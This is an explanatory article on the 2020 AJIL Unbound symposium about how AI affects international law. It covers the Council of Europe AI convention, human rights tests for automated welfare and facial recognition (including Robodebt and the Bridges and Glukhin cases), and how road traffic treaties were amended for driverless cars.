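# The 2020 AJIL Unbound symposium "How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect International Law?"

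## What was the 2020 symposium, and what did it ask?

"How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect International Law?" is a set of four short essays and an introduction that AJIL Unbound, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law* (AJIL), published on 27 April 2020 (volume 114, pages 138–162). International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding on their dealings with each other and, in some fields, on how they treat people. The five authors wrote about how the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by governments and companies affects those rules, and what guidance the rules already offer a government deciding whether to use it.

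AJIL Unbound publishes only symposia. Under its *Instructions for Contributors*, a proposal lists four to six essay topics on one theme. The symposium's editor invites the authors and reviews their drafts, as do the Unbound team and AJIL's editors-in-chief. Essays are meant to be short and readable by non-specialists. The 2020 essays are five or six pages each, so a brief treatment of a hard point may reflect the format.

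Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wrote the introduction. Malcolm Langford of the University of Oslo argues that critics of automated decision-making, in which software makes or prepares official decisions about people, should judge it on evidence and compare it with the real human offices and courts it would replace. Steven Hill, who had recently been NATO's Legal Adviser, argues that the alliance needs the support of all its members on AI, and on the data behind it, to avoid a backlash. Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina holds that two road traffic treaties, which require every vehicle to have a driver, can be read in several ways, and that states have more and less formal ways to settle which reading applies to automated cars. Daragh Murray of the University of Essex argues that before a state deploys an AI tool, it should ask whether the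 tool is "necessary in a democratic society", a test from European human rights law.

### How states make and change international law

No world parliament passes international law, so nearly all of it rests on the consent of states. One of the two main ways states make it is by treaty, which is a written agreement. States negotiate a text and sign it, but for most large treaties, signing commits a government to little more than not undermining the text. A state becomes a contracting party, with a duty to comply, when it ratifies the treaty, which often requires a domestic vote. Many treaties also take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them.

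Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. Both conditions are necessary. Governments greet visiting presidents with honour guards, for example, but no customary rule requires this because no government thinks the law demands it. There is usually little custom about a new technology at first, because few states have done anything with it yet and fewer have explained their conduct in legal terms.

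When states need to apply an old treaty to a new technology, they can amend the text, which requires fresh consent, often from every party, or they can keep the text and interpret it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the rules of interpretation, which come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of the parties' later agreements and practice under the treaty, and of other international rules that bind them. Drafts and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty serve as a supplement.

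Interpreting a law is quicker than amending it, but the law's wording limits how it can be interpreted. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. He thinks lawmakers must amend such wording before ships can sail without crews.

Three branches of international law matter most for the symposium. Human rights law governs what a state owes to people under its authority. The law on the use of force governs when one state may resort to force against another. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* (Fiveson 2020) gives the standard case, a response to an "armed attack". International humanitarian law governs how the sides may fight once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it.

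### Deeks's two questions, and the two uses she sets aside

In *Introduction to the Symposium*, Deeks (2020) asks how AI will change the substance of international law, meaning the content of its rules and what they cover. She also asks how existing law should guide states when they decide whether and how to deploy AI. Smith's essay mostly addresses the first question and Murray's the second.

Deeks gives several examples. Governments had begun to use facial recognition to identify suspects, record people's patterns of life and monitor people in quarantine with the coronavirus, and each use affects the rights to privacy, association and expression. One state might ask another to extradite a suspect based solely on an opaque algorithm's output, which would leave the second state's courts with little reasoning to examine. Self-driving cars and ships might one day cross borders. Deeks writes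 that states had no common understanding of how adequate existing law was for such developments.

She then describes two other ways AI may interact with international law. First, it could be used in negotiation and litigation. A state could use machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, to analyze its negotiating partners' many statements to the UN General Assembly and shape its own position accordingly. Before an arbitration, it could process information about the arbitrators faster, or look for patterns in past decisions that human readers had missed. Second, AI could help with enforcement. A state could place sensors to detect breaches of a weapons treaty and have AI monitor them, and lawyers in war crimes cases could use AI to search for evidence of guilt or innocence.

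Deeks leaves both out of the symposium because such tools "largely lie ahead of us", whereas the substantive developments are "in the here and now". She does not defend this division at length, but her examples partly support it. Governments were already using facial recognition in 2020, while she describes nearly everything on her list of negotiating and enforcement tools as something states "might" or "could" do.

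The distinction is less clear than that, though. She writes that self-driving cars and ships "ultimately may operate transnationally", which is also a forecast, and scholars were already working on the tools. She cites a 2017 article by Wolfgang Alschner and colleagues on data-driven international economic law. The categories can also overlap. States have often refused arms control treaties because they could not check whether the other side was complying. If AI made checking easy, some of those treaties might become possible, and a tool for enforcing the law would have changed its substance.

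The symposium's contents are also narrower than its title suggests. Deeks calls AI "certain to produce changes" in human rights, the use of force, transnational law enforcement, global health, intellectual property and international labour law, "among others". Two of the four essays address human rights, and only Hill's comes near the use of force. None addresses transnational law enforcement, health, intellectual property or labour. Four short essays could never have covered the whole list, but a reader looking for a survey of international law will find only a few topics covered.

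### The "traditional approach" and two alternatives

Deeks describes the essays as taking "a traditional approach to international lawyering", meaning that the authors start from existing law and ask how states can apply it to the new facts that AI creates. Sometimes this reveals a gap, as with the "manned" ship, or an ambiguity, as with the word "driver" in the road treaties. Sometimes the existing rule gives usable guidance, as Murray claims the human rights test does. Deeks concludes that international lawyers have to understand the basics of these technologies. That seems right, since nobody can say whether a piece of software "controls" a car without some idea of what the software does.

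The method depends on the assumption that states will want to maintain the legal system. Matthijs Maas had already questioned this in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). He begins with how any new technology unsettles law, directly by creating new entities or making new behaviour possible, and indirectly by changing what states want or value. He then describes three possible results for international law: states revise the rules ("legal development"), automated systems take over part of the law's work ("legal displacement"), or the rules erode ("legal destruction").

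Maas thinks displacement is unlikely. He grants that development could in principle deal with many of the problems. But in practice he expects AI to be destructive in key areas, because the gaps will be hard to patch and because AI gives powerful states capabilities that weaken their reasons to join legal regimes or comply with them. Deeks cites Maas's article once, for its pages on enforcement tools, and does not discuss its argument about erosion.

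Despite the word "destruction", Maas and the traditional lawyer both think that lawyers can usually devise a fix. They disagree about whether states will adopt it, and on Maas's reasoning that should depend on the stakes. Road traffic should be an easy case, since no great power gains a strategic edge from an outdated definition of a driver, but military AI should be a hard one.

According to Chesterman, Maas had become more measured by 2025, when he published a long book on the subject. The book treats AI as mostly speeding up and transforming activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, and Maas rejects the pessimism that would make governance pointless. Chesterman objects instead that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do, while a small number of private companies decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. This objection also applies to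 the 2020 symposium. Deeks mentions the role of companies in her summary of Smith's essay, but both of her questions are about what states do.

In 2023, AJIL Unbound published a more radical alternative, a symposium on "critical" work about law and technology. Fleur Johns of UNSW Sydney and Gregor Noll of the University of Gothenburg wrote its introduction, *Introduction to the Symposium on Critical International Law and Technology*, which does not mention the 2020 essays. They draw on a school of thought that treats the unjust effects of international law as built into its structure. Other lawyers would see those effects as defects to fix or misuse to stop. For this school, the words of a legal text are never enough to settle its meaning. Lawyers have to produce each settled reading repeatedly by argument, and the choice to argue in legal terms at all "is not politically innocent".

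Johns and Noll think computation adds a second layer of the same problem, because someone also has to settle what a system's output means. They give an example from Priya Gupta's essay in their symposium. Gupta argues that automated border control, military surveillance and financial evaluation entrench racial hierarchy through digital stand-ins for race, and that exposing the discriminatory results often won't remove them, because machine learning depends on bias to function.

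The approaches raise very different questions about facial recognition cameras at a railway station. A traditional lawyer asks whether this use, with this list of wanted people, meets the legal test for interfering with privacy. Maas's argument raises the question of whether a state that finds the cameras valuable will keep accepting that test. A critical scholar would ask what kinds of people the software sorts the crowd into, and whether passing a legal test mainly serves to make the sorting respectable. A lawyer who takes the test as given can easily miss that last question. But an official who must soon decide whether to switch the cameras on also needs an answer, and only the traditional method is designed to give one.

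### Were states slow to make new agreements?

Deeks wrote that states had been "slow to create new international agreements" on AI or to amend old ones. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the obvious test of that claim. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights and is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

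Work on the convention had already begun when Deeks was writing. Stoyanova traces it to May 2019, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework was feasible. One committee delivered the study in December 2020, and a second ran the negotiations. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The feasibility study had suggested a "framework" convention, which sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in how they carry them out. It gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to sign a looser treaty. Stoyanova finds that the negotiators then lowered the concrete level of protection further, notably by covering private companies only indirectly. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting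 for them. For all other private activity, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures.

Despite the hope that a loose text would bring states in, states have so far only signed the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in a copy of 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and then a wait of more than three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those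 three. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Updating it will be no quicker, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

Deeks's remark has therefore held up well, and it applies beyond this one treaty. Chesterman describes international responses to AI as still fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all of the seven most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

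The convention is also narrower than its title suggests. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The clause does require such activities to respect democratic institutions and applicable international law, including human rights law. But states already had most of these legal duties, so an intelligence agency that uses AI gains few new obligations.

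Article 3(4) goes further and excludes national defence from the convention, a limit that the European Commission (2025) traces to the Council of Europe's founding Statute. A party could still choose to apply the convention to its security services, but not to its armed forces' defence work. Even if it were in force, the convention would add nothing on military AI to the older treaties and customary law that lawyers had to work with in 2020.

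## Can human rights law decide when governments should use AI?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is not yet in force, so governments looking to international law for guidance on AI mostly find older human rights treaties. Malcolm Langford and Daragh Murray consider how much those treaties help. Langford writes about software that decides benefit claims or court cases, which affects the rights to social security and to a fair trial. Murray's main example is live facial recognition (LFR), which compares faces on a live camera feed with a watchlist and affects the right to privacy.

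### Langford's reply to the critics of automation

Langford was partly answering Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert who reports to the UN. Alston (2019), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, warned of governments "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". But he thought the technology could do poor people a great deal of good if governments changed their policies.

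Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, identifies three complaints in Alston's report. The first is inaccuracy. Langford cites 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario, affecting US$101 million of payments (Alston gives about 140 million Canadian dollars), and half a million flawed debt notices in Australia, worth US$0.85 billion. The second is that the systems fail to account for inequality, for example by basing decisions about one claimant on predictions about a wider group. The third is that governments can use neutral-looking software to disguise political decisions to cut budgets, narrow eligibility and toughen sanctions.

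Critics of automated judging make similar points. Langford's main example is COMPAS, software that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend when they decide a sentence. He groups the objections under four heads:

- **Discrimination.** Some evidence suggests that COMPAS disadvantages African-American defendants because it draws on data about their social background, though Langford notes that the research is divided.
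- **Legal accuracy.** Legal decisions are complex and particular, and governments may simplify the law to suit the software.
- **Transparency.** Litigants may get no reasons, and intellectual property rights may stop them from inspecting the algorithm.
- **Inequality between the parties.** A litigant who can predict or game the system gains an unfair advantage.

A human judge still passes the sentence when a court uses COMPAS, so it is not really a robot judge. This fits Langford's first reply, that critics look too narrowly at the software. Scholars of technology study "technological systems", meaning the whole arrangement of people, rules, offices and know-how in which a tool operates. In that sense, public administration was a technology long before computers, and Norway was already calculating housing benefits automatically in 1972. The older system was not reliably humane either, since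 welfare offices and courts have long excluded people, punished them informally and kept them under surveillance. Langford therefore wants human rights advocates to ask whether a digital tool worsens or relieves existing abuses.

Langford also asks for better evidence. He thinks human rights researchers tend to prefer anecdotes, and he warns against cherry-picking. The Ontario errors were clear in 2015, but he had trouble finding the same problem in later Auditor-General reports and wonders whether the province had fixed it. He wants to minimise danger wherever it comes from, and he says critics of the algorithmic "black box" should remember that officials and judges have a black box too, full of bias, custom, laziness and error.

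This is a reasonable demand, but Langford doesn't meet it himself. He gives no error rate for human caseworkers in Ontario or anywhere else. The lack of any mention of the problem in later audits is also weak evidence that it was fixed, since auditors don't check everything every year. And Alston reported problems in Ontario that a count of payment errors would miss. Staff had extra work, the system's decisions were very hard to understand, and caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get claimants treated fairly.

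Finally, Langford doubts that Alston's proposed remedies are enough. Alston wanted governments to give digital welfare a proper legal basis, keep a non-digital option, protect privacy and hold companies to account. Langford argues that people will also need digital tools of their own, such as JustBot, which helps people apply to the European Court of Human Rights, and a website that Australian campaigners used to automate complaints about the debt notices. He concedes that developers rarely build legal technology for such purposes and that most automation is meant to save money.

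### What the Australian scandal showed

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, is now the best-documented of these cases. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), it ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and relied on "income averaging". The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

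Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging turns this into A$500 for every fortnight of the year. If they truthfully reported no income while unemployed, they appear to have hidden A$500 each fortnight. Claimants had to explain such discrepancies, and those who failed to received a debt.

The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only in this way. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. In-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. Tribunals later rejected the method many times, but the government kept using it.

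In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Albanese quoted the passage in his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A court had approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, but documents the Commission uncovered later allowed claimants to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000.

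Much of this supports Langford's view of technology as a system. The software did arithmetic that a clerk could have done, and the worst failures were by officials and ministers. But Robodebt also shows a weakness in comparing how often humans and machines make errors. A wrong rule in an automated system harms everyone the system applies it to, while a clerk who misreads a file harms one claimant.

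It also supports Alston, who in 2019 listed the scheme among digital welfare projects whose legality governments had neglected. The complaints website, one of Langford's digital weapons, may have helped people to organise, but the compensation came from a class action and a public inquiry. The claimants sued for unjust enrichment, negligence and, later, misuse of public office, without relying on the international right to social security.

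### Murray's necessity test

Courts have mostly developed human rights law by judging what governments have already done, but officials need advice before they buy an AI system. In *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States’ Decisions to Deploy AI*, Murray tries to turn the courts' tests into questions a state can answer in advance. States have a duty not to violate rights, and they can't be sure of meeting it unless they look ahead, so Murray infers that they also have a duty to assess an AI tool's impact before deploying it.

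To pass the assessment, a measure that interferes with a right such as privacy must be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". Murray concentrates on the last requirement, for which the European Court of Human Rights looks for a "pressing social need", a proportionate response, and relevant and sufficient reasons. He reduces this to two questions, why the state needs this deployment and what alternatives it has.

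One of his examples is a police force that wants to use LFR to find people with outstanding arrest warrants. The force would work through these steps:

1. **State the objective precisely.** "Preventing crime" is a legitimate aim, but it describes nearly all police work. Finding people with outstanding warrants as they pass through a particular part of a city is specific enough to assess.
2. **Show why the objective matters.** The police should say whether they have trouble reaching people with warrants, and whether this is true of all warrants or only those for certain offences. Preventing murder is a much stronger social need than detecting petty theft.
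3. **Specify the circumstances.** The police must decide whether the cameras will run for a set period or continuously, whether software will analyse the data further, and who will have access to it. In a parallel example about terrorism suspects, Murray also wants clear criteria for putting someone on the watchlist.
4. **Compare the alternatives.** Officers can already check identities when they meet people, visit places a suspect frequents, and interview relatives and associates. The force should look at how often these methods work, how long they take, and how many wanted people reoffend in the meantime and how seriously. It should also estimate how likely a wanted person is to walk past the cameras.

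Murray wants the state to keep a record of its answers. If the police later wanted to use the same cameras for something else, they would have to start again, which would limit "mission creep".

The answers to these questions could differ from warrant to warrant. If people who miss a court date are usually found at home within a few days, scanning a shopping street for them adds little. The case for scanning is stronger when a violent offender has left every known address and the police have some reason to expect that person in the street.

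Murray also uses the comparison with older methods to distinguish between continuing an existing capability and a "step-change". Using LFR at a border to confirm that a traveller matches a passport is arguably a continuation, because officers already do this. Connecting LFR to a whole city's cameras and adding data analysis could let the state follow people's movements and map their personal networks. He seems to see this as a step-change, since even a much larger police force could not do it without the technology.

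When AI continues an existing capability, Murray thinks a state may count the savings in its favour, because it can spend the money on fulfilling rights elsewhere. When AI brings a step-change, the state gains a new power with no earlier equivalent to compare costs against, so savings should arguably play no part in the justification.

This rule is useful against justifying mass surveillance to save on police wages, but it will be hard to apply to borderline cases. Murray does not say on which side the arrest-warrant cameras fall. Enough officers with enough photographs could in theory watch a street for wanted people, though no force would pay for it. A network can also grow gradually. In its response to a government consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the civil liberties group Liberty described the Metropolitan Police doubling its deployments in a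 year and the installation of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Each addition can look like a continuation of the last, even if the eventual network would have counted as a step-change had it been introduced all at once.

Murray covers only the utility of a deployment. He calls harm "equally important" but leaves it to a later stage, when the state weighs it against utility and adds safeguards. So far, then, his method can rule out a tool that is useless or easy to replace, but not one that is useful, irreplaceable and too harmful to accept. The two stages are also harder to separate than he suggests, because a state can't identify the "less invasive" alternative without some measure of the harm each option does.

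### Two standards of comparison

Langford compares AI with the human failures it might replace, while Murray compares it with less intrusive ways of reaching the same end. If live facial recognition stopped fewer innocent people than officers working from photographs, that would count heavily in its favour on Langford's approach. Murray would still ask whether officers could find the wanted person by knocking on a door, without scanning thousands of passers-by.

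The more useful comparison depends on whether the state has to do the task at all. Someone must decide every benefit claim, so it makes sense to ask whether software or a caseworker would do it better. But the state does not have to scan faces in a shopping street, so comparing cameras with officers leaves out the option of not scanning. Robodebt is an awkward case for both comparisons because the government had to check for overpayments somehow, but did not have to do so by averaging.

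Shubha Ghosh reviewed the two essays together in April 2023 for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship. Ghosh contrasts one author, evidently Langford, who is "skeptical of human rights law and its potentially luddite tendencies" with another who sees that law as a check on new technology.

This reading overstates the disagreement. Langford objects to human rights scholars' habit of criticising automation before measuring its effects. He uses two human rights as his framework and ends by asking how automation can advance human rights. Ghosh's summary of the essay presents the right to a fair trial as a remedy for discrimination and secrecy in algorithms, a more confident claim for the law than Langford makes. The reading still has some basis, because Langford doubts that legal safeguards alone can control automated government, while Murray writes as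 if a state that asks the right questions will probably act on the answers.

### What courts have decided about facial recognition

Murray wrote while the leading British case was under appeal. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near police cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. South Wales Police used LFR on about fifty occasions and may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were not on a watchlist. The High Court rejected Bridges's claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds and won on three in August 2020, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

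His first ground succeeded because the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law". In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the rules did not make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist (the "who question") or where they could use the cameras (the "where question"), so individual officers had too much discretion.

Bridges lost on the second ground, proportionality. The court did not need to decide the point, but it held that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor, because the software deleted his image almost at once. It also refused to add up the effects on everyone else who walked past, reasoning that a negligible impact did not carry more weight "simply because other people were also affected". But it accepted that a challenge to a general policy, rather than to two particular deployments, might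 call for a wider view.

The third ground succeeded because the force had wrongly assumed in its data protection impact assessment that it was not infringing the right to privacy. The fourth, about whether the force had a proper policy document under the Data Protection Act 2018, failed because both deployments came before the Act took effect. Bridges won on the fifth because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the court had no clear evidence that it was.

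*Bridges* therefore supports Murray's method more than his chosen test. The judges wanted the kind of detail that he tells police to write down in advance, and a competent impact assessment. They also remarked that the answer to the "where" question may often follow from the watchlist, because police will go where they have reason to expect the people on it. This is close to Murray's point about whether a wanted person will pass the camera. But the police lost on legality, data protection and equality law. British courts ask whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, which is Murray's second question, but Bridges's lawyers made no submissions on it in the appeal.

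The European Court of Human Rights came closer to Murray's test in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him and arrested him at a station a week later. He said officers told him the underground's facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

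According to Strasbourg Observers (2024), Glukhin argued that the use of facial recognition failed every part of the three-part test because its legal basis was vague, it had no legitimate aim and it was unnecessary. The European Court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and held that using the technology to identify, locate and arrest him did not meet a "pressing social need". It also called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live facial recognition.

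*Glukhin* is the only case here in which a government lost on necessity, and it supports Murray's claim that the seriousness of the offence matters. But it was an easy case because the protest was peaceful and the offence trivial, so the ruling is little help in judging a police force that is looking for violent offenders. Its practical effect in Moscow is also doubtful, since Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

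In April 2026 the British courts returned to the question of legality. The Metropolitan Police had stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in central London because LFR had confused him with his brother (CMS, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's 2024 policy still left officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom they used the cameras. The High Court disagreed and upheld the policy under the rights to privacy, expression and assembly (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) points out that the claimants had framed their challenge narrowly, around whether the policy was clear and foreseeable, which left significant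 questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

Britain still has no dedicated statute on police LFR. The Home Office's *Options assessment* describes the existing legal basis as common law powers and a "patchwork" of legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation, promises new laws, tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the laws will be introduced through the Police Reform Bill, which covers England and Wales.

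If Parliament defines who can go on a watchlist and where police can put cameras, challengers will find it harder to win again on the first ground that succeeded in *Bridges*. They would have to argue that a particular use is unnecessary or disproportionate, and courts would need better evidence than they have had. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) cited 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year as proof of the technology's value. To answer Murray's second question, the police would also have to show how many of those people they would have found without the technology, and how much longer it would have taken.

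## Can treaties that require a driver accommodate driverless cars?

The human rights treaties that Langford and Murray rely on use broad terms such as "necessary", which judges can apply to new technology without a treaty amendment. The road traffic treaties are more specific because they require every vehicle to have a driver. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, Smith (2020) asks whether driverless cars can comply with that rule, and what states should do if they can't.

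### The two conventions

States signed the first Convention on Road Traffic at Geneva in 1949 and a second, much more detailed one at Vienna in 1968. Both provide a basis for national traffic laws and a framework for admitting foreign vehicles and drivers. Under Article 8 of the 1949 convention, every vehicle must have a driver, and drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 8 of the 1968 convention repeats these requirements in nearly the same words.

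By Smith's count, 52 states belonged only to the 1949 convention in 2020, 34 only to the 1968 convention and 47 to both, so the driver requirements bound 133 states in total. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a UN body also known as WP.1, administers both treaties.

The 1949 convention is much harder to amend than the 1968 convention. Two-thirds of its parties must actively accept a change, which in 2020 meant 66 of 99. States have proposed amendments but have never adopted one, so most observers regard the text as fixed. The UN called the conference that produced the 1968 convention partly because of this problem. Amendments to the 1968 convention don't need active acceptance, so a government that does nothing doesn't hold them up, and the parties have adopted several.

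Some participants in the Global Forum argue that the 1949 convention no longer binds states that joined both, because the 1968 convention "shall terminate and replace" it between the parties. Others reply that if states A, B and C sign a treaty, and A and B later sign a different one, A and B must still keep their original promises to C. The reply seems stronger, since the replacement clause covers only relations between parties to the 1968 convention. The 52 states that never joined it are in C's position.

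### Who or what is a driver?

Smith finds three main readings of the driver requirements:

1. **A driver is a human who can steer, brake and accelerate.** At least some automated vehicles have no such person and so break the rule.
2. **A driver is a human with strategic control.** Someone who chooses the destination or can tell the car to stop is enough, so every automated vehicle can have a driver.
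3. **The requirements do not apply.** The conventions did not contemplate automated driving, so these rules do not cover it.

The strict reading tends to appeal to states with civil law systems, which rest on legislative codes, especially if they have joined the 1968 convention and copied its rules into national law. The two flexible readings tend to appeal to states that have joined the 1949 convention without copying its rules into national law and that have common law systems, in which judges' decisions make up more of the law. Smith warns that there are exceptions.

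Both flexible readings have weaknesses. A taxi passenger also chooses the destination and can ask to stop, but nobody calls that passenger the driver. The reference to animals helps a little, since a person guiding a horse directs an animal that places its own feet. The claim that the rules don't apply has a different weakness, because lawyers normally apply general phrases such as "every vehicle" to later inventions. If driverless cars fell outside the driver requirements simply because nobody foresaw them, they might fall outside other traffic rules too.

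Smith also notes that states sometimes favor a reading of a treaty because the remedy it would justify looks achievable. A party to the 1949 convention that wants driverless cars has little hope of an amendment, so it has a strong reason to find that the text already permits them.

Two concerns led the Global Forum to look for an answer before the cars were ready. Some participants feared that an unresolved legal question would delay the technology. Others feared that companies would deploy it anyway, which would weaken international law by showing that states could ignore an inconvenient treaty. Smith describes the first concern as treaties threatening technologies and the second as the reverse.

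### The ways out

The least formal option was to record a flexible interpretation of the treaties. Governments that thought automated driving was already lawful wrote explanatory papers for the Global Forum and made sure its official reports were consistent with their view. In 2018 the Global Forum adopted a resolution by consensus recommending, among other things, that automated driving systems obey traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in ways that minimise danger.

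States that read the treaties flexibly thought this resolution supported their interpretation, because a body would be unlikely to give advice on deploying vehicles that its own treaties banned. States that read the treaties strictly saw the resolution as guidance that could apply alongside the driver requirements while they worked towards a formal amendment of the 1968 convention.

An amendment to the 1968 convention would give those states legal certainty, but it could create trouble under the 1949 convention. Suppose a state belongs to both and tells its parliament that the 1968 text must change because a car with no human at the controls has no driver. The amendment takes effect and driverless taxis begin operating. A state that belongs only to the 1949 convention then points out that this convention still requires a driver. The first state can hardly answer that the taxis do have one.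 It could claim that the 1949 convention no longer binds it, but that argument is weakest against a state that never joined the 1968 convention.

A third possibility was a new convention on automated driving, which could make the 2018 recommendations binding without changing the old treaties. This suited states that saw no conflict between automated driving and those treaties. If a state did see a conflict, the new convention would remove its old obligation only if every party to the old treaty joined.

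Some states that wanted an amendment hinted that they might act without the Global Forum if it took too long. They could send a proposal directly to the UN Secretary-General or withdraw from the 1968 convention. They could also seek a late reservation, which would exempt them from part of the treaty, or leave and rejoin with a reservation. When Smith wrote, the parties had preferred to act together. The hints still gave flexible states a reason to accept an amendment they thought unnecessary, since the alternative might have been a treaty with fewer members or more exceptions.

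The parties had also adapted the 1968 convention before. A 2006 amendment discouraged drivers from doing other things at the wheel, but its force varies by language. Drivers "shall minimize" such activities in English, "must avoid" them in French and "should avoid" them in Russian. The Global Forum later identified circumstances in which drivers may do other things. In 2016, the parties addressed doubts about driver assistance systems by listing conditions under which they would legally count as meeting the control requirement.

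### How "deemed to be satisfied" pleased both camps

The 2016 amendment became the model for the compromise. Under the draft that Smith quotes, the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that meets two conditions. The system must comply with domestic and any applicable international technical regulations for vehicles, and with domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate.

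Lawyers use "deemed" either to create a fiction, in which the law treats something as true that everyone knows is false, or to remove doubt about something that may well have been true already. A strict state can read the draft as a fiction that changes its obligations, while a flexible state can read it as confirmation that nothing needed to change. The flexible state can then keep saying that automated driving is also lawful under the unamended 1949 convention. Smith thinks this deliberate ambiguity preserved consensus and let the Global Forum move on from whether automated vehicles are legal at all to the conditions that would make them reasonably safe.

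Eight states, including France, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland, submitted a revised version, with an explanatory memorandum, for the Global Forum's September 2020 session. The amendment entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*. The operative text of Article 34 bis in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) matches Smith's draft except for capitalization. According to the same paper, the United Kingdom had not accepted the proposal as of October 2021. Under the 1968 convention's procedure, not accepting a proposal is different from rejecting it.

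The amendment also adds two definitions that Smith does not quote. An automated driving system is one that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis, and dynamic control means all the real-time work of moving the vehicle, such as steering, monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres. The definition does not list choosing a destination. The old disagreement therefore remains, because a state can still maintain that the passenger who chooses the destination is the driver.

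The compromise leaves safety to each state's rules, because Article 34 bis contains no safety standard of its own. Its effect is also limited to the territory where those rules apply. *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), the memorandum that the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published for the sponsors, explains that no party should have to accept automated driving merely because another party allows it. For example, Article 34 bis gives a driverless lorry that complies with French law no right to continue into Switzerland, although helping vehicles cross borders is one of the convention's main purposes.

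The wording covers the requirement to have a driver but leaves open how to meet the separate requirement that the driver be able to control the vehicle, which it does not mention. One answer is that nobody can break the control rule if the vehicle has no actual driver. That works for an empty car, but less well if a state regards the passenger as the driver.

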